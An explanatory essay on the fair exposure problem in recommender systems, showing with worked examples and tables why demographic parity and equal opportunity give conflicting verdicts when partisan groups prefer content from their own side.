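# Fair exposure when groups prefer content from their own side, and why standard group-fairness metrics fail

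## Two groups, two sources and a platform that chooses what each group sees

In algorithmic fairness, the fair exposure problem is how an online platform should divide content between groups of users with opposed tastes, such as the supporters of two political parties. Schoeffer, Ritchie and colleagues named the problem in *Online Platforms and the Fair Exposure Problem under Homophily* (2023). They noted that many standard measures of group fairness do not apply to it, because each group prefers content that matches its own identity. Unlike loan applicants, who all want the loan, readers of political news do not all want the same article, so it is not obvious what treating them equally would mean.

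### How a platform ranks content

A recommendation system is software that picks, from a very large stock of posts, videos or products, the few that a given user will see. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual method. The system uses records of past behaviour to learn a scoring function, s(u, i, c), which estimates how likely user u is to engage with item i in context c, such as the time of day or the type of device. Engagement can mean a click, a like, a purchase or time spent watching. The system scores a large set of candidates and lists them from highest to lowest score.

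Matrix factorization, an older method, illustrates where such scores come from. It represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, all of the same length, typically 20 to 100. To score an item for a user, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Nobody defines the entries in advance. The software fits the numbers to the data, and an entry might end up corresponding to something like comedy versus drama. On a platform full of political news, one entry could easily end up tracking party. The system would then send the two parties' supporters different articles, even though nobody had programmed it to consider party.

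X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its feed makes a good example. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version assembles the "For You" timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Machine-learning models predict how the user will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, have already been seen or look unsafe, and a last step mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

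The platform then has to combine its predictions into a single ranking. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the formula from the code that X released in 2023, which multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose, counting only those three reactions, that one post has a 10% chance of a reply, 10% of a retweet and 20% of a like. Its score is 1.35 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.55. Another post, with chances of 3%, 30% and 60%, scores about 1.0 and ranks lower, although the user is three times as likely to like it. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5.0 for a reply. If only the reply weight changes in this example, the scores become 0.7 and 0.75, and the order reverses. Few pairs are this close, though, and Li and Gao found that the new weights as a whole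 barely changed the order of posts. Unlike the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

Other large platforms work on the same principle. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) write that ranking algorithms choose content largely by predicted views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. They also report critics' worry that this selects for content that confirms people's identities.

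### Exposure as something to divide

Exposure means being shown an item. It is scarce because no one reads 1,700 posts. Posts at the top of a list also get far more attention than the rest, whether or not they deserve it (position bias), and giving one article the top slot means taking it from another. A platform that ranks content therefore also distributes exposure, even if nobody there thinks of ranking that way.

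De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor of what users value would leave open whether exposure is allocated fairly. Suppose a platform correctly predicts that a certain kind of user has a 31% chance of liking one article and a 30% chance of liking another. Ranking by score puts the 31% article on top for every such user, so a one-point difference in the forecast becomes a very large difference in how many people see each article. The puzzle about groups with opposed tastes would therefore remain even if the platform could predict everyone's tastes perfectly.

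Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, stress the distinction between exposure (what people see) and preference (what they like). The two are easy to confuse when reading a platform's data, because a user who never clicks on articles from the other side may dislike them or may never have seen one.

People also engage with content they dislike. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study, led by Ziv Epstein, that compared the content of 715 X users' feeds with the personal values they gave in a survey. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, which the researchers attribute to people often engaging with what angers them. If replies counted as a sign of preference, a conservative who constantly argues with liberal posts would appear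 to like them. Schoeffer and colleagues avoid some of this problem by modeling liked exposure, which counts only users who click on an article and then like it. They take this to be a proxy for more meaningful engagement than a click.

### What group fairness compares

Many tests of algorithmic fairness compare groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes measures that check whether an algorithm gives a certain result to the same percentage of each "socially salient" group, and notes that most of the literature deals with algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens, such as loans or bail. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines group fairness as equality of aggregate statistics across groups fixed in advance, often by race, gender or age. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are both tests of this kind. A bank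 would satisfy demographic parity if it approved the same share of applications from women as from men, whatever happened to any particular applicant. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains the focus on race and gender by noting that they have shaped people's chances across whole societies. An employer who turned away left-handed people would be acting arbitrarily, but left-handedness would call for special concern only if it limited people's opportunities everywhere. Political affiliation is a less standard case than race or gender, partly because people can change it. But people can also change their religion, and the chapter still treats religious discrimination as objectionable.

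### Homophily and partisan news

Homophily is the tendency of people to be connected to, and share with, people like themselves. It differs from a preference for content from one's own side, which concerns what a person likes rather than whom they know. The two usually occur together, as they do in American political news.

Republicans and Democrats prefer different news sources. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* surveyed 9,482 US adults in March 2025, counting people who lean toward a party as its supporters. Among Republicans, 57% regularly got news from Fox News and 20% from CNN. Among Democrats, 48% regularly got news from CNN and 18% from Fox News. The groups also differed in which source they trusted, so the gap is not just a matter of habit or chance. CNN was trusted by 58% of Democrats and actively distrusted by 58% of Republicans, while Fox News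 was trusted by 56% of Republicans and distrusted by 64% of Democrats.

The gap was still there a year later. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) polled 2,102 US adult citizens in May 2026 and computed each outlet's net trust, the share who find it trustworthy minus the share who find it untrustworthy. Net trust in CNN was 85 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and net trust in Fox News was 85 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

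Republicans rely heavily on one network, while Democrats spread their attention over many outlets. Some sources have no clear side. For example, Pew Research Center found that 10% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans regularly got news from Forbes. Assuming that each group prefers its own source is therefore a simplification, though only a slight one for Fox News and CNN.

Evidence of homophily comes from who follows and retweets whom. Halberstam and Knight studied Twitter during the 2012 US elections and found that 33% of liberal users followed conservatives and 20% of conservative users followed liberals. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) uses their study as a benchmark. The data are old, and the users all followed politicians, so they were probably stronger partisans than most. Still, *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) found a similar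 division in the 2020 election, when media accounts clustered by political leaning and the audiences of Democratic and Republican political accounts overlapped little.

At least some of this comes from the users rather than the ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared two feeds on Twitter before it became X, one in reverse chronological order and one ranked by engagement, and found more partisan homogeneity among the accounts people saw in the chronological feed. Switching off the engagement ranking would not have given those users a balanced mix of news, and might have made the mix less balanced.

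### Four feeds for two groups

Suppose a platform has two equal-sized groups of users, A and B, and two articles to show. One article comes from source a, which is aligned with group A, and the other from source b, which is aligned with group B. The articles are equally well written and accurate, and each user sees exactly one. A user has a 0.6 chance of liking an article from their own group's source (preferred content) and a 0.2 chance of liking one from the other source (non-preferred content).

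The example simplifies a model by Schoeffer and colleagues. In that model, users differ in how likely they are to like each article, and they decide whether to click before they decide whether they like what they read. When a user likes an article, the next user to arrive sees it too. That next user belongs to the same group with a probability above one half, which is how the model represents homophily. The example here covers only the first showing and combines the click and the like into one number, so homophily does not affect it.

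The figures 0.6 and 0.2 are invented, not estimates. The shares of each party that regularly use Fox News and CNN happen to follow a similar pattern, but watching a network regularly is not the same as liking one of its articles.

The crudest assumption is that each user sees only one article. Schoeffer and colleagues made it to keep the mathematics manageable, though they also point out that a platform has few slots for promoted content and that people mostly click on the first article they see. The assumption also makes the competition for exposure plain, because a user who sees a does not see b.

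The platform's whole decision now comes down to two numbers: the share of group A that sees source a, and the share of group B that does. Working out how a group fares is simple. If a share x of the group sees its own source, the average chance that a member likes the article is

0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.4x,

which runs from 0.2, when nobody in the group sees its own source, to 0.6, when everybody does. A group split evenly between the two sources gets 0.4.

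The platform can set the two shares in infinitely many ways, but four feeds are enough to show the disagreements. In the sorted feed, each group sees only its own source. In the single-source feed, everyone sees source a. The even mix shows a to half of each group and b to the other half. In the one-sided mix, everyone in group A sees a, while half of group B sees a and the other half sees b.

| Feed | Group A sees | Group B sees | A's chance of liking it | B's chance of liking it |
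|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feed | all a | all b | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Single-source feed | all a | all a | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Even mix | half a, half b | half a, half b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One-sided mix | all a | half a, half b | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A platform that showed each user the article they were most likely to like would produce the sorted feed, since everyone has a 0.6 chance of liking an article from their own side and a 0.2 chance of liking one from the other. The 0.4 in the even mix is an average over the group. Half of the group has a 0.6 chance of liking the article they see, and the other half has a 0.2 chance. If the platform picks the halves at random, everyone has the same 0.4 chance before the articles are assigned, but each person still sees only one side.

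People's first reactions to the table tend to conflict, because each feed can seem fair by one test and unfair by another. The single-source feed shows everyone the same article, but group B likes it only a third as often as group A does. The sorted feed gives both groups the best possible chance of liking what they see, but neither group ever sees articles from the other side. The one-sided mix gives B the same 0.4 chance of liking what it sees as the even mix does, and gives A a higher chance, but only B's members read articles from the other side.

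## Demographic parity, equal opportunity and the outcome everyone is assumed to want

The standard group metrics grew out of decisions like lending, in which people apply for something and an algorithm answers yes or no. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") stands for the answer, with Ŷ = 1 for yes and Ŷ = 0 for no. Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires the same rate of yes answers in both groups:

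P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

The left side of the formula is the probability that a member of group A gets a yes, and the right side is the same probability for group B. Because the formula compares only these rates, a bank can satisfy it while lending to people who are unlikely to repay, as long as it approves both groups at the same rate.

Equal opportunity brings in a second quantity, Y, which is the fact about the applicant that the bank wants to predict. For a loan, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing only the applicants with Y = 1:

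P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = 1)

This means the bank must approve the same share of each group's repayers. The same paper defines a stricter condition, equalized odds, which adds the matching equation for Y = 0, so the bank must also approve the same share of each group's future defaulters.

### Three banks

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same loan, and 60 people in A and 40 in B would repay it. A perfect bank can foresee who will repay, and it lends to exactly those people. A lopsided bank has good data on group A and none on group B, so it lends to 50 of A's repayers and to 50 members of B picked at random, of whom about 20 will repay. A typical bank has decent but imperfect data on everyone.

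| Bank | Approved in A | Approved in B | A's repayers approved | B's repayers approved | A's defaulters approved | B's defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lopsided | 50% | 50% | 83% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Typical | 49% | 45% | 75% | 75% | 10% | 25% |

The perfect bank fails demographic parity even though it makes no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in the metric, because a lender that predicts repayment perfectly can hardly be accused of discriminating, and forcing it to lend differently may cost a lot. The lopsided bank passes demographic parity, even though someone in A who would repay has an 83% chance of a loan and someone in B who would repay has only a 50% chance. A shortage of data on one group is enough to produce this gap, even if nobody at the bank intended it.

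Equal opportunity handles both cases better, because the perfect bank passes and the lopsided bank fails. The typical bank also passes, but it fails equalized odds because it lends to 10% of A's defaulters and 25% of B's. It isn't obvious which group this hurts, because A's defaulters lose out if a loan is good even for people who can't repay it, while B's lose out if such a loan ruins them.

### Where the shared good comes in

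None of these formulas has a term for what people want. Demographic parity doesn't depend on which answer is the good one, because equal rates of yes across groups also mean equal rates of no. A city could apply it to parking fines as easily as a bank applies it to loans. Equal opportunity does depend on which outcome is labelled 1. Suppose 1 meant "would default" for Y and "refused" for Ŷ. The formula would then compare the shares of future defaulters that the bank turns down. The typical bank would fail, because it turns down 90% of them in A and 75% in B.

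Somebody therefore has to decide which outcome is worth having. Hardt and colleagues call Y = 1 the "advantaged" outcome and give as examples not defaulting on a loan, getting into college and getting a promotion. These examples mix things people do, such as repaying a loan, with things others give them, such as a promotion, but the outcome people would prefer is clear in each case. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, likewise define equal opportunity for a case with "a single beneficial outcome". They later concede that some applications may have no beneficial outcome that everyone accepts, and that a few members of a group may want something different from the majority.

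Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, make it possible to point to the exact step. They start from an idea of the political philosopher John Rawls: people who are alike in everything that can justify unequal results should have the same prospects, whatever group they come from. Each person has an advantage

u = a − d,

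where a is what the person actually gets out of the decision and d is what the person ought to get. The principle requires that, among people with the same d, u has the same distribution in both groups. To turn this into a metric, one has to fill in a and d. Setting a = Ŷ and giving everyone the same d produces demographic parity. Setting a = Ŷ and d = Y produces equalized odds. The two metrics differ over what people deserve, but a = Ŷ in both, which means that a yes is worth 1 and a no is worth 0 to whoever receives it.

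This shows that the assumption is enough to justify the metrics, but leaves open whether it is necessary. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, point to one possible justification without it: using the metrics for diagnosis, so that a gap between groups is a reason to investigate how a system works. That seems right, but people still need some idea of what would count as a problem. A gap in loan approvals is worth investigating because people want loans, while a gap in how much cricket news two groups see probably isn't.

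Finocchiaro and colleagues state the assumption most plainly. They write that most fairness definitions in machine learning take a positive classification to be "an equally valuable outcome for everyone". They contrast this with social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, which lets people rank the possible outcomes differently from the start. Jessie Finocchiaro and co-author Faidra Monachou also worked with Schoeffer and colleagues on the fair exposure problem, a case in which the assumption fails.

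### An older objection

Well-known earlier critics of demographic parity had a different complaint. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes three cases in which parity holds and the result is still plainly unfair to individuals. In one, called "reduced utility", the most talented students in a minority group S go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organization that wants talented people but knows nothing about the culture of S recruits from economics.

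Suppose each group has 100 students, of whom 20 are very talented and 20 (not necessarily the same ones) study economics. The organization hires all the economists, so it takes 20% of each group and satisfies demographic parity exactly. But the economists outside S are the 20 very talented students, while those in S are all less talented, so the organization hires none of the very talented students in S.

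The name refers to the organization's utility, though S's best students lose as well. All of them would have liked the job, so the case is about merit, not taste. The hiring clearly violates equal opportunity, because if Y = 1 means "very talented", the hiring rates among students with Y = 1 are 100% outside S and 0% inside it. Applying equal opportunity in this way does not help when two groups of readers want different articles.

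In another case, a firm picks unqualified members of S so that it can later point to their failure as a reason not to hire from S. The remaining case is closer to a news feed. An advertiser shows an ad to members of S who are likely to want the product and to outsiders who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, but nearly all the clicks come from S. This case separates being shown something from wanting it, but it still involves only one product, which some people want more than others do.

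### Good, good for everyone, equally good

People often confuse three assumptions. The first is that the outcome is good, meaning people generally want it. A stronger one is that it is good for everyone, so nobody would be better off without it. The strongest is that it is equally good for everyone.

If a share r of a group gets the outcome, and it is worth v on average to those who get it, the group's average gain is r × v. Demographic parity compares only r, so equal rates mean equal gains only if v is the same in both groups. Demographic parity therefore needs the "equally good" assumption, at least on average. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) criticize standard metrics in general for comparing favorable decisions and leaving out their consequences, and they propose versions that measure welfare instead.

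A more modest reading of demographic parity assumes less. If group B's approval rate is lower, one can say that the bank refused something worth having to a larger share of B's members, without claiming to know how much it was worth. This reading only requires the outcome to be good for every applicant, but that includes those who would default, because demographic parity counts them too.

Equal opportunity needs the same assumptions, but only about people with Y = 1. A loan must benefit those who would repay it, and equal rates mean equal gains only if the benefit is the same for repayers in A and B. The loan's effect on defaulters is irrelevant. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) overlooks this when it objects that the classical metrics assume the same benefit for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. Its example is a treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms everyone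 else through side effects. That is a good objection to demographic parity but a weak one to equal opportunity, which leaves out the healthy patients. Equalized odds also withstands it, because it compares sick patients in one group with sick patients in the other, and does the same for healthy patients. The treatment can help the sick and harm the healthy, as long as each effect is the same in both groups.

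The assumption that the outcome is good matters least for equality itself. If a fine harms everyone equally, fining both groups at the same rate spreads the harm equally.

A loan usually helps the borrower, but one that ends in default can be worse than a refusal. Suppose a repaid loan is worth +10 to the borrower and a defaulted one −10. The lopsided bank makes 50 loans to each group. Group A repays all 50, for a total gain of 500. Group B repays 20 and defaults on 30, for a total loss of 100. Group B would have been better off if the bank had refused everyone in the group, yet the bank satisfies demographic parity.

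Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, make the same point about mortgages and college places. In their simplest college example, a completed degree is worth 170,000 and every other result is worth nothing. If a college admits 80% of each group, but admitted students from one group are 20 percentage points less likely to finish, that group's average gain is lower by 170,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 27,200. The example still assumes that a degree is worth the same to everyone who finishes one, so the gap arises because a smaller share of one group finishes. Fadina and Schmidt acknowledge that they might have to rework some of their results if the values themselves differed between groups.

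Bail is a useful test because the usual positive prediction is one that no defendant wants. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) note in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which American courts have used, most commonly predict whether a defendant will re-offend. Y = 1 then means re-offending and Ŷ = 1 means a prediction of it. With these labels, equal opportunity would require a court to flag the same share of future re-offenders in each group. That may be useful to the police, but it does little for a defendant who would not re-offend. Letting Y = 1 mean "would not re-offend" and Ŷ = 1 mean "released" fixes this.

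The relabeling works because practically every defendant wants to go home. But release matters more to some defendants than to others. An hourly worker, for example, can lose a job after two weeks in jail. These differences average out if hourly workers are equally common in both groups, but otherwise equal release rates can hide unequal harm.

**Job advertisements** are closer to the problem of a feed, because the platform is distributing exposure. Finocchiaro and colleagues report research in which women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs than men with similar profiles. This can happen without any employer asking for it. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* explains that advertisers of jobs and courses compete for slots with other advertisers, some of whom will pay more to reach particular groups. For example, a woman may not see a job ad because a fashion brand outbid the employer.

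When a job ad is shown to men more often than to women, most people would call that a loss for women without checking how many of them wanted the job. For well-paid jobs in general, this is reasonable. But no particular ad is useful to everyone. An ad for night-shift nurses is no use to a retired accountant, and if men and women differ in their interest in a job, showing the ad to both at equal rates gives them unequal value. A platform could compare only people who are qualified and looking for work, since the ad is worth roughly the same to each of them. This amounts to equal opportunity with Y = 1 for a promising applicant. It also helps that being shown an unwanted job does little harm, and that hardly anyone wants the opposite of a good job.

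### The same assumption in networks

Some researchers have extended these ideas to networks, in which a person's chances depend on a chain of earlier steps or on who passes things on to them. Schoeffer and colleagues discuss two such projects as related work and conclude that neither applies directly to their own problem. They describe one, RAWLSNET, as dealing with a setting where everyone strives for the same outcome.

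Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, take up Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, according to which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same chance of a good position. They model a society as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows for influence and a table of probabilities for each variable. In their main example, family background affects test scores, college admission and the chance of a good job. The system then adjusts one table, such as the one for college admissions, until

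P(Q | J) = P(Q | J, S),

where Q is getting the good job, J is talent and S is family background. Once talent is known, in other words, family background should make no further difference to the chance of a good job. The condition has the same shape as equal opportunity, with talent in the place of Y = 1.

Another test of the method used real data about students in India, with gender as S, school marks as a stand-in for talent and an above-median salary as Q. Among students with high marks, 62% of the men and 34% of the women reached the higher salary, compared with 51% and 31% among those with low marks. After the system changed who got internships in the model, the chance of reaching it was 48% for both men and women with high marks and 43% for both men and women with low marks.

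Nearly everyone wants a higher salary, other things being equal, but jobs often differ in other ways that people care about. This model counts a graduate who turns down a bank for a worse-paid job at a museum as someone who missed the good outcome. Rawls's principle allows for her choice, because it compares only people who are equally willing to use their talents. The model of the Indian students has no variable for ambition, so if men and women wanted different things from work, any resulting difference in salary would count as unfairness. Discrimination may well explain most of the gap, but the model can't be used to separate its effect from that of preferences.

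In *Pipeline Interventions*, Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues (2020) study a similar chain, from birth through schools and colleges to jobs, and ask how best to spend a limited budget on changing people's chances of moving from one stage to the next. Each final position v has a reward R(v). Suppose there are two jobs, with rewards of 10 and 4. Children from a rich neighborhood have an 80% chance of getting the better one, so their expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Children from a poor neighborhood have a 30% chance, so their expected reward is 5.8. Raising their chance to 50% would increase it to 7.

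The budget can be used to maximize either the average reward or the reward for the worst-off starting point. Either way, R(v) depends on where people end up, not on who they are. The model also assumes that no two final positions have the same reward, so everyone shares a single ranking of jobs from best to worst. It therefore can't represent a farmer's daughter who would rather farm than practice law.

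For exposure itself, the closest case is fair content spread. Swift, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Fair Content Spread via Edge Suggestion in Social Networks*, start from the fact that content travels from friend to friend, so a platform can change who receives it by changing which new friends it suggests. They call the spread fair if every group receives the same expected amount of content per member:

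(1/|g₁|) Σ F(v) = (1/|g₂|) Σ F(v)

Here |g₁| is the number of people in the first group, F(v) is the estimated probability that the content reaches person v, and each sum runs over the members of one group. This is demographic parity with receiving the content as the positive outcome. On a network of half a million people, the paper's method cut the gap between groups from 3.9% to 0.04% while increasing the total spread by 43%.

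Swift and colleagues have health information, news and job openings in mind. Counting every delivery as a gain makes sense for content such as a vaccination clinic's opening hours. But they add in a footnote that the groups could also be defined by political affiliation. Suppose the groups are the supporters of two parties and the content is one party's campaign video. The equation holds when the video reaches both groups at the same rate, and each opponent who receives it counts as much toward fairness as each supporter.

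## What the two metrics say when groups want different content

Schoeffer and colleagues dismiss many of the standard tests in one sentence as "not applicable in our setting". They don't spell out why, but the argument is roughly that using demographic parity or equal opportunity as a test of fairness requires someone to choose one outcome as the good one. If group A wants article a and group B wants article b, neither article is the good outcome for both. Whoever runs the test must either choose an article that only one group wants or describe the outcome so that it fits both groups, as in "an article from your own side". With that description, the test measures how well each group's feed suits it instead of who gets a particular thing.

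Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation Independence*, require only that what the system recommends be statistically independent of a sensitive feature, so nobody has to decide which outcomes are good. Their example is matching people with jobs without letting socially sensitive information influence the result. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a user or a manager specifies the sensitive feature. If it is political affiliation, knowing someone's group shouldn't help you predict what the platform shows them. But somebody still has to decide how to describe what the platform shows, and whether the platform meets the requirement depends on that description.

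### One feed, two verdicts

Let x be the share of group A that sees source a, and y the share of group B that does. If the positive outcome is "shown source a", demographic parity requires x = y. If the positive outcome is "shown one's own source", the rate is x in group A and 1 − y in group B, so demographic parity requires x = 1 − y.

| Feed | Shown source a (A, B) | Verdict | Shown own source (A, B) | Verdict |
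|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feed | 100%, 0% | Fails | 100%, 100% | Passes |
| Single-source feed | 100%, 100% | Passes | 100%, 0% | Fails |
| Even mix | 50%, 50% | Passes | 50%, 50% | Passes |
| One-sided mix | 100%, 50% | Fails | 100%, 50% | Fails |

The sorted feed and the single-source feed swap verdicts when the label changes, although nothing about the feeds has changed.

Measuring "shown source b" instead of "shown source a" doesn't change the verdicts, but it changes which group seems to be missing out. In the sorted feed, source a is shown to 100% of group A and 0% of group B, so B seems to be missing out. For source b the rates are reversed, so A seems to be missing out, even though each group got the article it prefers on average.

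Using "shown source a" as the label also treats every showing as a gain. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, explain why this suits loans better than recommendations. An applicant is happy to get a loan even if the bank should have refused it under its policies, but a mistaken recommendation is just an item the user doesn't care for.

"Shown one's own source" is a reasonable description even though it means a for one group and b for the other, because people use such descriptions all the time. A hospital that serves every patient a dinner they can eat treats them equally in a way that a hospital serving everyone the same beef stew does not. But using this label to test fairness means assuming that it's good for people to see their own side's content. Someone who worries about echo chambers thinks the sorted feed is the problem, and would be unlikely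 to accept a test that rates it as perfectly fair.

One could try to fix demographic parity by requiring it under both labels, which would at least stop a platform from choosing the label that makes its feed look fair. Only an even mix passes both tests, because if x = y and x = 1 − y, both shares must be one half.

The two equations give a definite answer, but it doesn't depend on what people want, because the chances 0.6 and 0.2 appear in neither equation. Suppose members of both groups had a 0.6 chance of liking a and a 0.2 chance of liking b, perhaps because b is badly written. Showing everyone a would then be best for everyone, but the equations would still require showing b to half of each group. In the original example, moving from the sorted feed to the even mix lowers each person's chance of liking the article they see from 0.6 to 0.4. That may be worth it if seeing the other side's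 news has some further value, but that needs a separate argument.

The single answer also depends on having only two sources. If there is also a neutral source c, the platform passes whenever it shows a to some share s of each group, b to the same share s, and c to everyone else. The share s can be anything from zero to one half, so a feed that shows everyone only c also passes.

Enforcing parity under one label can be worse. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) points out that when people have diverse preferences, enforcing statistical parity may harm the group it is meant to protect. A platform can raise group B's exposure to a from 0% to 100%, matching group A's, by switching from the sorted feed to the single-source feed. Group B's chance of liking its article then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while group A's doesn't change.

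Metrics that researchers use have a similar ambiguity. Vassøy and Langseth distinguish parity for each item from parity over all items, where opposite differences between groups can cancel out. Suppose a platform correctly predicts how likely users are to enjoy each article. Group A's scores are 0.6 for article a and 0.2 for article b, and group B's are the reverse. Both groups average 0.4, so the overall gap is zero, even though the gap for each article is 0.4. Of the 47 studies in the survey, six use the overall gap and four use a version of the item-by-item gap, so the two sets of studies would reach different conclusions about this platform.

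### Equal opportunity, one source at a time

Equal opportunity looks more promising because it applies only to qualified people, and "qualified" could mean "would like the article if shown it", which brings preferences into the formula. With two articles, the natural approach is to apply the test to each one separately.

Suppose each group has 100 members. In group A, 60 would like article a and 20 would like article b. In group B, 20 would like a and 60 would like b. The platform doesn't know which members would like which article, so when it shows an article to part of a group, it picks members at random.

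The single-source feed shows source a to all 60 members of group A who would like it and to all 20 such members of group B, so the rate for a is 100% in both groups. It shows source b to nobody, so the rate for b is 0% in both groups. The feed passes for both sources, even though 20 people in group A and 60 in group B miss an article they would have liked, a loss three times as large in B.

Some people like both articles, which reduces the loss. If liking one article is independent of liking the other, each group has 12 people who like both, 48 who like only their own side's article, 8 who like only the other side's and 32 who like neither. The single-source feed then shows 48 people in B an article they don't like when they would have liked the other one, six times as many as the 8 people in A.

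Equal opportunity doesn't detect this because it compares rates among qualified people, regardless of how many each group has. This is intended for loans, since it lets the perfect bank pass. But for articles, the number of people who would like b is the demand for b, and dropping b hurts the group with more demand. Similarly, if a bank stops offering farm loans in a district where most farmers belong to group B, it approves 0% of qualified farmers in both groups and so satisfies equal opportunity for farm loans exactly.

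The metric does detect a problem in the sorted feed. All 60 members of A who would like article a see it, but none of the 20 members of B who would like it do, and the reverse is true for article b. A conservative who would enjoy a liberal columnist has a fair complaint if the platform never shows her one because of how other conservatives behave. Yet this feed satisfies demographic parity with the label "shown one's own source".

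The platform picks people at random within each group, so those who would like source a see it at the same rate as everyone else in their group. Equal opportunity for source a therefore requires x = y, and for source b it requires 1 − x = 1 − y. Both conditions are equivalent to demographic parity with the label "shown source a", so the two metrics give the same verdict on each of the four feeds, even though equal opportunity takes preferences into account.

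Another option is to combine the two articles and measure the share of its possible likes that each group gets to give. Each group has 80 possible likes, 60 for its own side's article and 20 for the other's. In the sorted feed, both groups give 60 of the 80, or 75%. In the single-source feed, A gives 75% and B gives 25%. The combined test therefore passes the sorted feed and fails the single-source feed, the reverse of testing one source at a time. But the combined rate is the group's chance of liking the article it is shown, divided by 0.8, so this version measures welfare.

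Unlike the perfect bank, a platform that knows exactly what each person likes can fail the source-by-source test. A platform with one slot per user can't show both articles to the 12 people in each group who like both. If it shows each of them the article from their own side, all 60 members of A who like article a see it, but only 8 of the 20 members of B who like it do (40%). The platform fails the test even though everyone who likes at least one article sees one they like.

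It could pass by showing 9 of those 12 people in each group the other side's article, which would bring all four rates to 85%. Nobody's feed would get better or worse, since these people like both articles. The general cause, as Vassøy and Langseth note, is that the number of recommendations is fixed while the number of correct items varies from user to user.

### Measuring errors instead

*Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) considers how group differences in taste affect fairness in recommendation systems generally. It argues that demographic parity is "only appropriate when preferences are unrelated to the sensitive features", and that gender, race and age do influence what people like. Its main example is a system that recommends university courses. In 2010, women earned only 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science, so most ratings of computer science courses come from men. A system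 trained on those ratings may underestimate how much a particular woman would enjoy programming. The paper treats this error as the unfairness. If women and men differ in what they like, the system should predict different ratings for them.

They proposed four measures, all based on the average error for each item in each group. Let e be the average predicted rating minus the average true rating, so that e is negative when the system underestimates a group's interest. For one item, the measures are:

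- Value unfairness: |e_A − e_B|
- Absolute unfairness: | |e_A| − |e_B| |
- Underestimation unfairness: |max(0, −e_A) − max(0, −e_B)|
- Overestimation unfairness: |max(0, e_A) − max(0, e_B)|

The score for the whole system is the average over all items. Suppose the system estimates women's interest in a course 0.5 points too low and men's 0.5 points too high. Value unfairness is 1, because the errors go in opposite directions, while absolute unfairness is 0, because they are the same size. Underestimation and overestimation unfairness are both 0.5. Underestimation matters most where a missed recommendation is harmful, as when a top student never hears about a subject she would excel in. Overestimation matters more when each recommendation takes a long time to look into.

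The main advantage of all four measures over parity is that they are zero whenever the predictions are right, however much the groups' tastes differ.

Yao and Huang tested the measures on simulated ratings of 300 courses by 400 students. The courses were of three kinds: science and engineering courses, courses that appeal mostly to women and courses that appeal mostly to men. Students had an 80% chance of liking a course that suited them and a 20% chance otherwise. Women who enjoy science made up 10% of the students and women who don't made up 40%, and for men the figures were reversed. The simulation also skewed which courses students rated. The researchers then trained a matrix factorization model on the ratings, sometimes adding a penalty for one kind of unfairness. These are some of the results, where ratings run from −1 to 1 and lower scores are better for the first four measures:

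| Penalty in training | Prediction error | Value unfairness | Under-estimation | Over-estimation | Gap in average predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value unfairness | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Gap in average predicted rating | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

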